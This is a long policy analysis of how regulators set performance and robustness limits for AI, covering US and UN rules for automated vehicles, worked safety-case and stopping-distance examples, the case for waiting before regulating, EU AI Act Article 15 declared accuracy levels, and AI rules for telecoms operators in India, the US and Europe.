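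The United States has no federal performance test for automated driving, so companies must follow state laws that differ from one another. In December 2020, NHTSA asked for comments on a framework to define and assess the safety of automated driving objectively (*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, 2020). It is now starting again with a rulemaking on performance assessment (RIN 2127-AM99). It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", or things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and to find an objective and repeatable test for each. The agency also wants metrics that predict safety outcomes for each competency and track those outcomes once vehicles are on the road.

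Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in July that he wanted standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He aims to finish them before the president's term ends in January 2029. The agency scheduled the first step, an advance notice asking for public comment, for October 2026. An advance notice sets no binding limits, and a formal proposal with its own comment period must follow before a final rule. NHTSA has also consulted on its updated framework for automated vehicles, and NACTO, an association of city transport officials, sent recommendations in September (*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities*, 2026).

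### Rain, glare and unfamiliar objects

The test conditions in FMVSS 127 exclude much of what makes driving difficult. NHTSA tests on dry roads, and not in rain, snow or fog or at temperatures below freezing. In daylight tests, the car may not drive towards a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon, which rules out the glare that blinds cameras and drivers. These limits apply to the requirement itself as well as the tests. The text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, says the braking system must operate "under the conditions specified in S6", the section that sets out the test conditions, so a car whose emergency braking stops working in a downpour doesn't clearly breach the standard.

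NHTSA reports that 72% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in clear weather, so up to 28% happen in conditions that the tests omit. Performance can be much worse in those conditions. When the American Automobile Association simulated rain on the windscreens of several cars in 2021, about a third of the runs towards a stationary dummy car at 56 km/h ended in a collision.

Regulation 157's model driver has a similar limitation, since the calculation assumes a dry road with good grip. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the gap needed in the example grows from 16.6 m to about 19 m, and the cut-in at 18 m becomes unpreventable. The crash would then not count as a failure, although a careful driver would have slowed down when the rain began.

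Regulators leave these conditions out largely to keep the tests repeatable. A failed test can lead to a recall, so the test has to give the same result in Arizona as in Michigan. That is easier on dry asphalt, which is much the same everywhere, than in rain, which varies from minute to minute. NHTSA accepts that a safety standard cannot efficiently test some real-world variability, and says it allows for this when estimating lives saved. The agency can add a condition when enough people die in it, as it did with darkness, and the spray equipment used in the 2021 tests suggests that rain could follow. However, each added condition multiplies the number of tests. Eight scenarios at six speeds, in five kinds of weather and three kinds of light, would require 720 runs, even without repeats.

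Unfamiliar objects are harder to include than weather, because a regulator has to think of them first. In FMVSS 127, the vehicle ahead is always in the same lane and facing the same way as the tested car, and the pedestrian is always a standard mannequin. The tests include no cyclists, overturned lorries or people in wheelchairs. Small differences in appearance can greatly affect how a neural network performs. In IIHS tests published in 2025, one of three cars didn't slow down at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. Manufacturers can also tune their systems to the official mannequin, as they have designed cars to do well in crash tests.

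Driverless cars have already run into this problem. Claims Journal reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A test for school buses would be fairly easy to write, because the buses look alike and the law specifies when to stop. It is harder to write a test for construction zones, because their cones, signs and barriers vary, and a worker may wave traffic through a red light.

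Both rules include requirements beyond the tests. FMVSS 127 requires a car to detect when dirt or another obstruction on a sensor stops its braking system from meeting the standard, and to warn the driver. Regulation 157 requires the system to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors, such as rain and fog, and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer describes how the system does this, and an assessor judges whether the description is convincing, without a fixed pass-or-fail test.

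## Two cases against a general number: audited safety arguments and waiting for evidence

Regulation 157 leaves rain and fog to an assessor's judgement. New UN rules on automated driving extend that method to the whole vehicle. The manufacturer argues that its system is safe, and an authority audits the argument. Another group, mostly in the United States, would set no limit for now and rely on the courts, existing law and the removal of outdated rules.

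Supporters of audited safety arguments think no single metric can capture safety on an open road. A list of tests omits whatever its writers didn't think of, and an overall crash rate can hide a cluster of crashes outside schools, just as the scan classifier's overall score hid its poor accuracy at one hospital. A safety case requires the manufacturer, which knows the system best, to list possible failures and show what it has done about each one, including hazards nobody has written a test for.

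### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task within an operating domain. The technical requirements come in two legal forms (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and each country that applies it accepts the others' approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves whether to write it into law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" do so.

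According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the general standard is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, meaning the staff, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control hazards from development until the vehicles leave service. The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the vehicle and supports it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must show that its simulator is credible, because simulated pedestrians who are easier to detect than real ones could make a car look safer than it is. The authority reviews the safety case and may run its own tests to confirm the results.

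After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues add that the rules assume the software doesn't learn while driving, so the system on the road behaves like the one the authority assessed until the manufacturer updates it.

In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, includes the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

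Some numbers remain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment that the drafters proposed in May, which would require the vehicle to store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The amendment also sets a deceleration of 4 m/s², about half that of an emergency stop, in a table on falling back to a "mitigated risk condition". Neither number limits how often a vehicle may fail, and Sidley finds no quantitative performance requirements in the draft.

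The draft does contain one absolute requirement, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this allows no collisions at all and sets no sample size or confidence level. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls it unachievable, because sensors get dirty and other road users behave unpredictably. Under a less strict interpretation proposed by SAE International and listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a single crash in testing would not automatically bar a vehicle. If the system helped to cause a crash during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the cause and show, before approval, that it had dealt with the problem.

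Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports 62 parties, so 13 objections would block the regulation. Otherwise it takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected start within about a month of the vote, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

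### A safety case for heavy rain

Suppose that a company wants approval for a driverless taxi in a city with heavy downpours. The American braking tests take place on dry roads, so passing them would tell the authority little. If the company includes heavy rain in the taxi's operating domain, its safety case has to cover it. With invented figures, a fragment might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
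|---|---|---|
| In rain of up to 30 mm an hour, the taxi stops for a pedestrian in its path | At worst, the taxi detects a pedestrian 22 m away. It slows to 40 km/h in such rain, and from that speed it stops within 18 m | 600 track runs under a spray rig, and measured braking distances on wet asphalt |
| The taxi recognises when the rain exceeds 30 mm an hour | It combines two signals, the laser light that raindrops reflect and the city's weather radar | Six months of road data, checked against rain gauges |
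| In heavier rain, the taxi parks somewhere safe | It slows further and drives to the nearest stopping place on its map | 10,000 simulated trips, 50 of them repeated on a track to check the simulator |

The 18 m in the first row comes from the usual formula for stopping distance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, a taxi travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, needs

$$11.1 \times 0.5 + \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 18\ \text{m}$$

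At 50 km/h the taxi would need 26 m to stop, but it might first detect someone at 22 m, so the claim depends on the taxi slowing down.

The assessor looks for gaps and may find that every dummy in the 600 runs wore light clothing. If a dark raincoat cuts the detection distance to 16 m, the taxi can't stop in time from 40 km/h, and the claim is false. The company can lower the speed to about 37 km/h, improve the sensors, or take heavy rain out of the operating domain. The taxi would have passed a fixed test with a standard dummy, and nobody would have checked the effect of a dark raincoat.

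The fragment still needs a threshold. If the taxi detected the dummy in time in all 600 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 0.5%, or one pedestrian in 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often people step into the road during downpours and how often a careful driver would fail to see them. Under the UN rules, the company proposes a limit and the authority accepts or rejects it. Another company could propose one in 50 for a similar taxi, and a different authority might accept it.

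### UL 4600 and the British driver standard

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers the content of such arguments in more detail. It lists many hazards, design faults and weaknesses in evidence that a developer has to consider, and it requires an independent assessment of the safety case. The lists make it harder to overlook a gap like the missing raincoat, and they give different assessors the same starting point. Like the UN rules, the standard sets no pass mark for driving, so an assessor can't use it to determine whether one miss in 200 is good enough.

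Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark as the UN rules. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim is wider, because an automated taxi that drives as well as a careful human could still make the roads more dangerous if it replaced bus journeys and added traffic.

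The Act gives no crash rate or reaction time for its careful driver. The government called for evidence on the safety principles in 2025. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, wrote in July that Britain had yet to develop secondary legislation and guidance on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. He expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval. Unlike Regulation 157, those rules don't specify how to calculate a careful driver's performance, so they would leave open how careful the driver must be.

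### Who judges the argument

Safety cases need capable reviewers, and the Alliance maintains that no country has the technical capacity to assess one in the depth that the UN rules expect. This claim is partly self-interested, because the Alliance opposes any review before sale in the United States. But engineers who favour safety cases see a similar difficulty. The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes giving the regulator a summary because the full safety case may be impractical to scrutinise. Such a summary could omit important details, though. For the taxi, it might report 600 runs in heavy rain without a miss but not what the dummies wore.

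Manufacturers also choose much of what counts as success. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that safety cases without independent assessment could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. It considers the comparison with a hypothetical human driver insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The carmakers' association agrees on that point, complaining that the rules require manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are enough, which in its view creates an infinite number of possible tests.

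Assessors will differ too. The Alliance argues that a review of a company's processes depends on the judgement of whoever carries it out, even if that is a third party. Mutual recognition makes this worse, because one weak assessor could set the level for many countries. If one authority accepts a miss rate of one in 50 and another insists on one in 1,000, a company can get approval from the first and then sell the vehicle in the second authority's country. The draft regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities. When Switzerland asked in January whether these also cover authorities that receive another country's approvals, the United Kingdom replied that they cover only the authority that grants them.

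Defenders can answer that assessors will converge as they gain experience and share guidance. The 2026 draft guidance on interpreting the UN rules is meant to help them do so. A proposal from the European Commission would have assessors judge coverage by considering the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and compliance with traffic law together, because none of these is enough alone. Another proposal would let the assessor choose confirmatory tests inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. For the taxi, that could mean a test with a dummy in a dark raincoat, or one in rain of 35 mm an hour to check whether the taxi parks.

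The guidance is much weaker on acceptance criteria, and it can't create new obligations. Under one proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept of the human driver. They could model a reference driver or describe how a good driver would behave, and no approach is presumed better than another. For tests of how users respond when the system hands back control, the Commission proposed removing references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number. SAE International's suggested wording on "unreasonable risk" is close to circular, because a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk".

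The guidance will also arrive after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) puts the guidance's possible adoption in March 2027. Some governments wanted to finish it sooner, but others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The drafters meet again in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with the safety-case provisions on the agenda.

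Other measures could strengthen the audit. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the state agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, wants third parties to review safety cases and manufacturers to update them as data come in. AAMVA (2026) also asks for public summaries that protect trade secrets. These would let outsiders notice if two companies had accepted very different miss rates. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether an automated driving system is ready for release. Such criteria could at least make companies answer the same questions.

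A regulator could also combine safety cases with fixed limits. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles sets performance requirements and tests, but also requires documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are too complex for tests alone. Consumer Reports insists that submitting a safety case should not exempt a manufacturer from safety standards. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle detects people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would in effect set a minimum threshold. It could cover common cases, such as an adult crossing in daylight, and leave assessors more time for less common ones, such as roadworks or pedestrians in raincoats.

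### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, argues that regulators know too little about AI to write detailed rules yet. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) recommend "strategic forbearance", meaning that regulators apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while collecting evidence. They warn that early rules for a technology with so many uses tend to ban beneficial uses and miss the real harms. They write that regulators who act too soon "foreclose the option to gather more information through market experimentation". The organisation discloses that its funders include firms with interests on both sides of these questions.

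Fruits and colleagues base much of the case for waiting on option value, the economic term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Suppose a regulator is considering a strict limit for driverless cars. If the cars are worse than they look, the limit would save 100 lives a year. If they are already good, it would cause 60 more deaths a year by keeping them off the road. The regulator thinks the two equally likely, and two years of data would show which is true. Imposing the limit permanently now saves an expected 20 lives a year, or 200 over ten years. Waiting two years, and then imposing it only if it helps, saves an expected 50 a year for the remaining eight, or 400.

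The advantage of waiting disappears if the regulator can repeal an early limit. Imposing the limit at once and repealing it after two years if it does harm saves an expected 20 lives a year for two years and then 50 a year for eight, a total of 440. So the case for waiting depends on early limits being hard to reverse. Fruits and colleagues cite telecommunications in the 1980s and 1990s, where, according to the policy analyst Adam Thierer, rigid rules delayed digital networks and mobile phones. But they also recommend that future AI rules expire automatically unless renewed, which would make early limits easier to reverse and weaken the argument for delay. NHTSA's proposal to postpone its braking standard before the first deadline also suggests that limits are not always hard to change.

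Waiting also puts lives at risk. In the example, if the cars turn out to be worse than they look, the limit would have saved 200 lives during the two-year wait. That risk is worth taking only if the wait produces the evidence. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and in 2026 it sought to renew the requirement with less paperwork and a sharper focus on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven, because ten crashes in a million miles is 100 times the rate of ten in 100 million.

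### Barriers, spaceflight and the courts

Supporters of waiting also want regulators to remove rules that assume a human operator. American standards still require a foot control for a car's brakes, which makes little sense in a taxi without a driver. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. NHTSA took 15 months to seek public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020, before the agency had decided. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 vehicle standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones.

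This is a good reason to rewrite old rules, but not to avoid new limits. When the World Forum adopted its rules for automated driving, it also amended about 90 regulations to fit vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. Fruits and colleagues themselves suggest replacing the requirement for a steering wheel with proof that the vehicle can stay in its lane, avoid obstacles and obey traffic signals. An agency that adopted this would have to decide how reliably the vehicle must do each, and would therefore be setting a robustness threshold.

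Fruits and colleagues use commercial spaceflight as their model for waiting. A 2004 law barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. The FAA still had to license launches and protect the general public, and passengers had to receive written warnings and give informed consent. Fruits and colleagues credit the law with helping to create an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations, and believe the FAA now has enough flight data to write good standards. Congress set the ban to end in 2012 but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

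The precedent fits driverless cars badly. Space tourists sign a form accepting the risk, and the 2004 law kept protection for people on the ground, who had not. Most of the people a driverless car puts at risk, such as pedestrians, have not accepted the risk either. At most, the comparison supports waiting to regulate dangers to passengers who have accepted them.

Until there are specific rules, supporters of waiting would rely heavily on liability to prevent harm. A company that has to pay for the deaths it causes has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so without an agency's approval. But compensation comes only after someone is hurt, and Consumer Reports points out that American vehicle regulators also mostly act after the harm is done. Courts may still have to set a limit. If a taxi hits a pedestrian in heavy rain, a judge or jury may have to decide how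 far away it should have detected them, and the next court may choose a different distance.

Liability also depends on whether the injured person can obtain evidence, and the company holds much of it. The Alliance worries that safety cases, incident reports and recorded driving data would expose manufacturers to an "unprecedented legal burden" in American courts, and it wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in lawsuits. Such protection might encourage engineers to write down their doubts. But if the taxi hit a pedestrian in a dark raincoat, the pedestrian would need to show that the company had tested only with light clothing, and the protection could prevent the pedestrian from using the company's own analysis of that gap as an admission.

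## Levels declared by the provider, in the EU AI Act and in telecommunications

Under another approach, the provider of an AI system declares in advance how well the system performs and in what conditions, justifies the figure, and answers to the regulator if the system falls short of it.

The argument for declared levels is that the provider knows the use best. Suppose a mobile operator uses AI to switch off transmitters at night to save electricity. Switching off the wrong one does little harm in a city centre, where neighbouring masts cover the same streets, but in a mountain valley with a single mast it cuts off calls to the ambulance service. The operator has the coverage map and can set a strict limit on errors for the valley and a looser one for the city. A regulator that had to choose one error rate for the whole country would either waste electricity in the city or risk cutting off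 the valley. Choosing a single level is even harder for a law like the AI Act, which covers exam marking and water supply in the same articles.

A declared level is also easy to enforce, because the regulator only has to compare it with a measurement. Paul and Nandy automated such checks for the advice chatbot described earlier. The automated checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. But their results also weaken the premise that providers know how their systems fail. A provider is in the best position to find out, but the company that ran this chatbot had never tested it against attacks, and its staff reviewed only 50 of its 12,000 answers a day.

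### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no metric or minimum threshold. Under other articles, the provider must define both in advance, test the system against them, and state in the instructions for use what accuracy and robustness users can expect. For critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the declared levels before the system goes on sale.

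The infrastructure category covers AI that is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure or people but isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a water pressure monitor or a data centre's fire alarm controls. A telephone network can't function without the software that routes its calls, so by this description Article 15 would not apply to much of the AI in telecommunications. But the Act's formal definition includes any component whose failure endangers health or safety, so a lawyer could argue that Article 15 does apply.

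None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the deadline Paul and Nandy were writing for. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver them by 30 April 2025, and Tamponi and colleagues later expected them in early 2026. The standard that covers accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. Systems that follow it will be legally presumed compliant only after the standards bodies finish it and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

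Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify four legal problems that any such standard will have to address. One is that the Act uses "robustness" only for resistance to unintentional errors and faults and treats resistance to deliberate attacks as cybersecurity, while machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both. A faulty transmitter and a criminal's jammer can therefore distort the measurements a network's AI receives in the same way, but fall under different paragraphs of Article 15. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, by contrast, includes unintentional causes in its definition of a cyber threat, and a certificate under that law can count towards compliance with Article 15.

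The Act also applies to whole systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backups, so a provider can pair a fragile model with a backup that takes over when the model fails. A model that scores 70% could be part of a system that almost never fails. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act doesn't explain what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness, and doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. A provider that declares 90% could mean 90% on the day of sale or in every month of use.

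### Sector standards beneath general ones

The Commission's formal request for the standards (M/593) allows specifications for particular sectors and uses. A standard that can't cover every purpose must at least offer providers a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. The JRC prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary, but it also expects the general ones to be clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible for robustness, because what a system must withstand depends so much on its setting.

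They propose a layered approach instead. General standards would define terms and principles, and beneath them, each sector would have a standard listing the perturbations its systems are likely to meet, with their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could suggest additions, so the advice could be updated between official revisions.

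A list of perturbations would stop providers from declaring a high score on an easy test. In Paul and Nandy's second case, the safety filter of a program that writes marketing text blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of misleading claims that were technically true. A provider that can choose the test will declare the 99.2%. The proposal does less to constrain the declared level, since providers would still select from a range of options. A repository that depends on companies' suggestions could also fill up with tests that their products already pass.

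### The reward for a modest declaration

Paul and Nandy's formula, which combines a floor with a tolerated drop from the declared level, gives providers an incentive to declare less than they can achieve. With a floor of 80% and a tolerated drop of 5 points, a provider that declares 92% must reach 87%, while one that declares 82% need only reach 80%.

Now suppose that the two providers sell equally good systems, which both really achieve 92%. The more modest one has bought itself seven extra points of leeway with a stroke of the pen:

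| Declared level | Required level | Room to get worse, if the true level is 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 87% | 5 points |
| 88% | 83% | 9 points |
| 85% | 80% | 12 points |
| 82% | 80% | 12 points |

If a software update lowers both systems to 84%, they fail on 160 of every 1,000 test inputs instead of 80. The provider that declared 92% is then in breach, but the one that declared 82% is not. Declaring less than 85% gives no added advantage because the floor applies instead, so a provider that cares only about passing would declare 85% or less.

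Even an honest provider has a reason to declare a level below its system's true pass rate, because test results vary by chance. A system with a true pass rate of 90% has about a 7% chance of scoring below 87% on a test with 200 inputs, and almost no chance of scoring below 80%.

The provider in Paul and Nandy's scheme also declares the tolerated drop, so it could declare a high level, such as 92%, and a drop of 12 points, which brings the required level back to 80%. Only the floor would come from an outside source, either a published benchmark or a harmonised standard once one exists. Paul and Nandy accept that all three numbers currently rest on expert judgement, and they expect court decisions and enforcement to improve them. Until then, the floor provides almost all the protection.

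Competition could correct this if buyers compare declared levels. Telecoms operators already promise business customers a level of service by contract. A promise of 99.95% availability allows about 22 minutes of downtime a month, and the customer usually gets a credit if downtime exceeds that limit. An operator that promised only 99% would lose customers to its rivals. But competition protects only people who choose the product. Someone calling an ambulance does not choose the vendor of the software that routes the call, and never sees the software's instructions for use.

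A regulator could instead set the tolerated drop itself and have an independent laboratory measure the starting level. Both providers in the example would then have to reach 87%, whatever they declared. Providers would no longer gain by declaring a low level, but much of the reason for having declarations would disappear, and a better system would still have to meet a higher requirement. Raising the floor as the technology improves would also help. This works best in a sector with similar products, where a regulator could also most easily set a single limit.

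Financial incentives can also encourage honest declarations. Suppose an operator's licence fee falls by €1,000 for every percentage point it declares, and it pays a penalty of €3,000 for every point by which it falls short. An operator certain of reaching 92% does best to declare 92%. Declaring 82% would forgo €10,000 in fee reductions, while declaring 95% would save another €3,000 but incur €9,000 in penalties. An operator unsure of its result does best to declare the level it has a two-in-three chance of reaching. If the penalty per point is 20 times the fee reduction, it does best to declare the level it has a 95% chance of reaching, which is much like a confidence requirement. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has used a menu of terms based on a similar principle to get honest cost forecasts from network companies. The scheme needs a reliable measurement of the shortfall and a penalty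 that the company will actually pay.

### What AI does in a telephone network

Telecoms regulators have mostly left performance levels for AI to the operators, even though AI now makes many of the decisions that keep a network running. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) describes systems that find congestion, forecast demand, allocate capacity and predict equipment faults. Anil Kumar Lahoti, who chairs the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), said in a speech that AI also manages radio spectrum and saves energy (*AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced*, The Hitavada, 2026). Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* reports that Indian operators block about 400 million spam calls a day.

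At that scale, if one blocked call in 1,000 is legitimate, Indian operators wrongly block 400,000 calls a day, some of which could be from a hospital or a bank's fraud department. A limit on missed spam alone would encourage operators to block legitimate calls, just as a braking test with few checks for false alarms favours unnecessary braking.

Systems that control the network can fail in ways that spread. An energy-saving system trained on ordinary nights may switch off transmitters while thousands of people are fleeing a flood. A system that moves phones from a crowded cell to its neighbour can overload the neighbour, then move them all back. Nolte and colleagues call this a feedback loop, because the model's output changes its later inputs. If one model controls every cell in the country, a single unfamiliar input, such as a corrupted clock signal, could cause the same mistake in all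 of them at the same time.

An AT&T outage in February 2024 shows how fast automation can spread a mistake, although the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) traced it to a misconfigured piece of equipment, not to AI. In response to the error, the network's automatic protections disconnected customers' phones. The FCC found that the outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to the emergency number 911.

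The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that Lahoti said in September that operators should know whether they can quickly override a wrong decision and whether services continue when an AI function is unavailable. He also said they should avoid creating new single points of failure. A regulator could fairly easily turn his questions into thresholds, for instance by limiting how many seconds an override may take or setting a minimum share of calls that must still connect with the AI switched off.

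### India's draft guidelines and robustness rating

TRAI's draft guidelines of 30 October 2026 would require operators to manage these risks but would not specify how much failure is acceptable. *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the fullest description. An operator's board would approve a policy that classifies each AI system as high, medium or low risk, according to its importance to the network, its effect on finances and operations, and its possible effects on consumers. A designated officer would have to approve every system before use. The operator would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying a system, and a committee under a senior executive would oversee its safety. The operator would also record and investigate all AI incidents and report the critical and high-severity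 ones to TRAI.

All the duties that EconoTimes lists are procedural, and none sets a numerical limit on errors, downtime or lost performance. An operator would have to validate a system that steers traffic, but it could decide for itself whether losing 1% or 5% of calls during a sensor fault is acceptable. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* adds that even the deadlines for reporting incidents have not yet been set.

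The draft is broader than the AI Act in two useful ways. It covers any AI in an operator's networks or services, so an operator could not avoid it by arguing that routing software isn't a safety component. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports that it also makes operators answerable for systems they buy from vendors. But EconoTimes mentions no duty to declare a level of performance to users, which the AI Act imposes. Without a declared level, TRAI would have nothing to compare a measurement with. The simplest addition would be to have each operator state a tolerance for every high-risk system in its policy and send it to TRAI.

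TRAI's earlier recommendations on AI were firmer, calling for legally binding obligations for high-risk uses (TRAI, 2023). The new draft applies the national AI guidelines of February 2026 to telecommunications, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The government's summary of those guidelines, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes them as based on principles and as putting "innovation over restraint". TRAI originally asked for comments by 27 November, but its list of consultations now includes an extension letter for the draft and still marks the draft as open.

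A number could also come from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's telecoms ministry. TEC already has a standard for rating the fairness of AI, in which an assessor identifies the risks of bias, sets metrics and thresholds, and then tests the system (*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, 2025). BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards for* reports that a ministry official said in 2024 that TEC was developing a similar standard for robustness. Suraksha's *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* (November 2024) describes it as a proposed voluntary standard for telecoms networks and digital infrastructure. Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time* suggests that companies might certify themselves and publish ratings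 on measures such as the time taken to restore service.

The robustness standard was still in preparation at the time of those reports. TEC has since released a standard for recording AI incidents (Bansal, 2025, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*). The incident standard may be more useful than the robustness standard at first, because TEC could use incident records to learn which failures a rating needs to measure.

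A public rating would partly solve the problem of vendors declaring low performance levels. If operators could see that one vendor's software restores service in two minutes and another's takes 20, a vendor would no longer gain by understating its performance. Vendors that certify themselves would be tempted to overstate it, however, so someone else would need to spot-check the ratings.

### The FCC and ETSI

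The FCC has no robustness requirement for the AI that runs telephone networks. Its best-known decision on AI, from February 2024, was that the legal restrictions on artificial voices in automated calls also apply to AI-generated voices. In December 2025, the president ordered the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could make developers disclose more about their models, but disclosure alone would not require network operators to meet any level of robustness. For now, the FCC regulates results through its rules on outages and emergency calls, and leaves the choice of software to the operator.

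ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has written a security standard for AI in every sector, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles for a system's life from design to retirement, and deals with threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in a model's input. Developers and operators have to assess threats, test systems before release, keep records and monitor behaviour in use.

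EN 304 223 is more specific than TRAI's draft about what could go wrong, but it has no pass mark either. An operator could assess the risk that an attacker feeds false measurements to its traffic system, test for it, document a poor result and accept the risk. The standard also does not cover the floods, crowds and broken sensors that count as robustness issues under Article 15. An operator that followed both EN 304 223 and TRAI's guidelines would have thorough procedures but no external limit on how many calls its AI may lose.

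### Tolerances that infrastructure already has

Infrastructure regulators set numerical limits for the service as a whole. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, allows operators to drop at most 2% of calls. This limit applies whether an engineer or an AI chose the transmitter settings, and it doesn't depend on anything the operator declares. However, it is an average, so a system can meet it over a month and still fail badly during a flood.

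Availability targets have the same strength and weakness. Telecoms engineers often aim for "five nines", or equipment that works 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A target of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes. An operator can work back from such a target to a limit for its AI. Suppose the AI makes 20,000 changes to a region's network every year, and the operator lets it cause up to a fifth of the 53 minutes of downtime. If reversing a change that cuts off service takes five minutes, the AI may make two such mistakes a year, or one in 10,000 changes. If it takes only one minute, the AI may make ten, or one in 2,000. Faster recovery can make up for a less accurate model, which helps explain why restoration time is among the suggested measures for TEC's rating.

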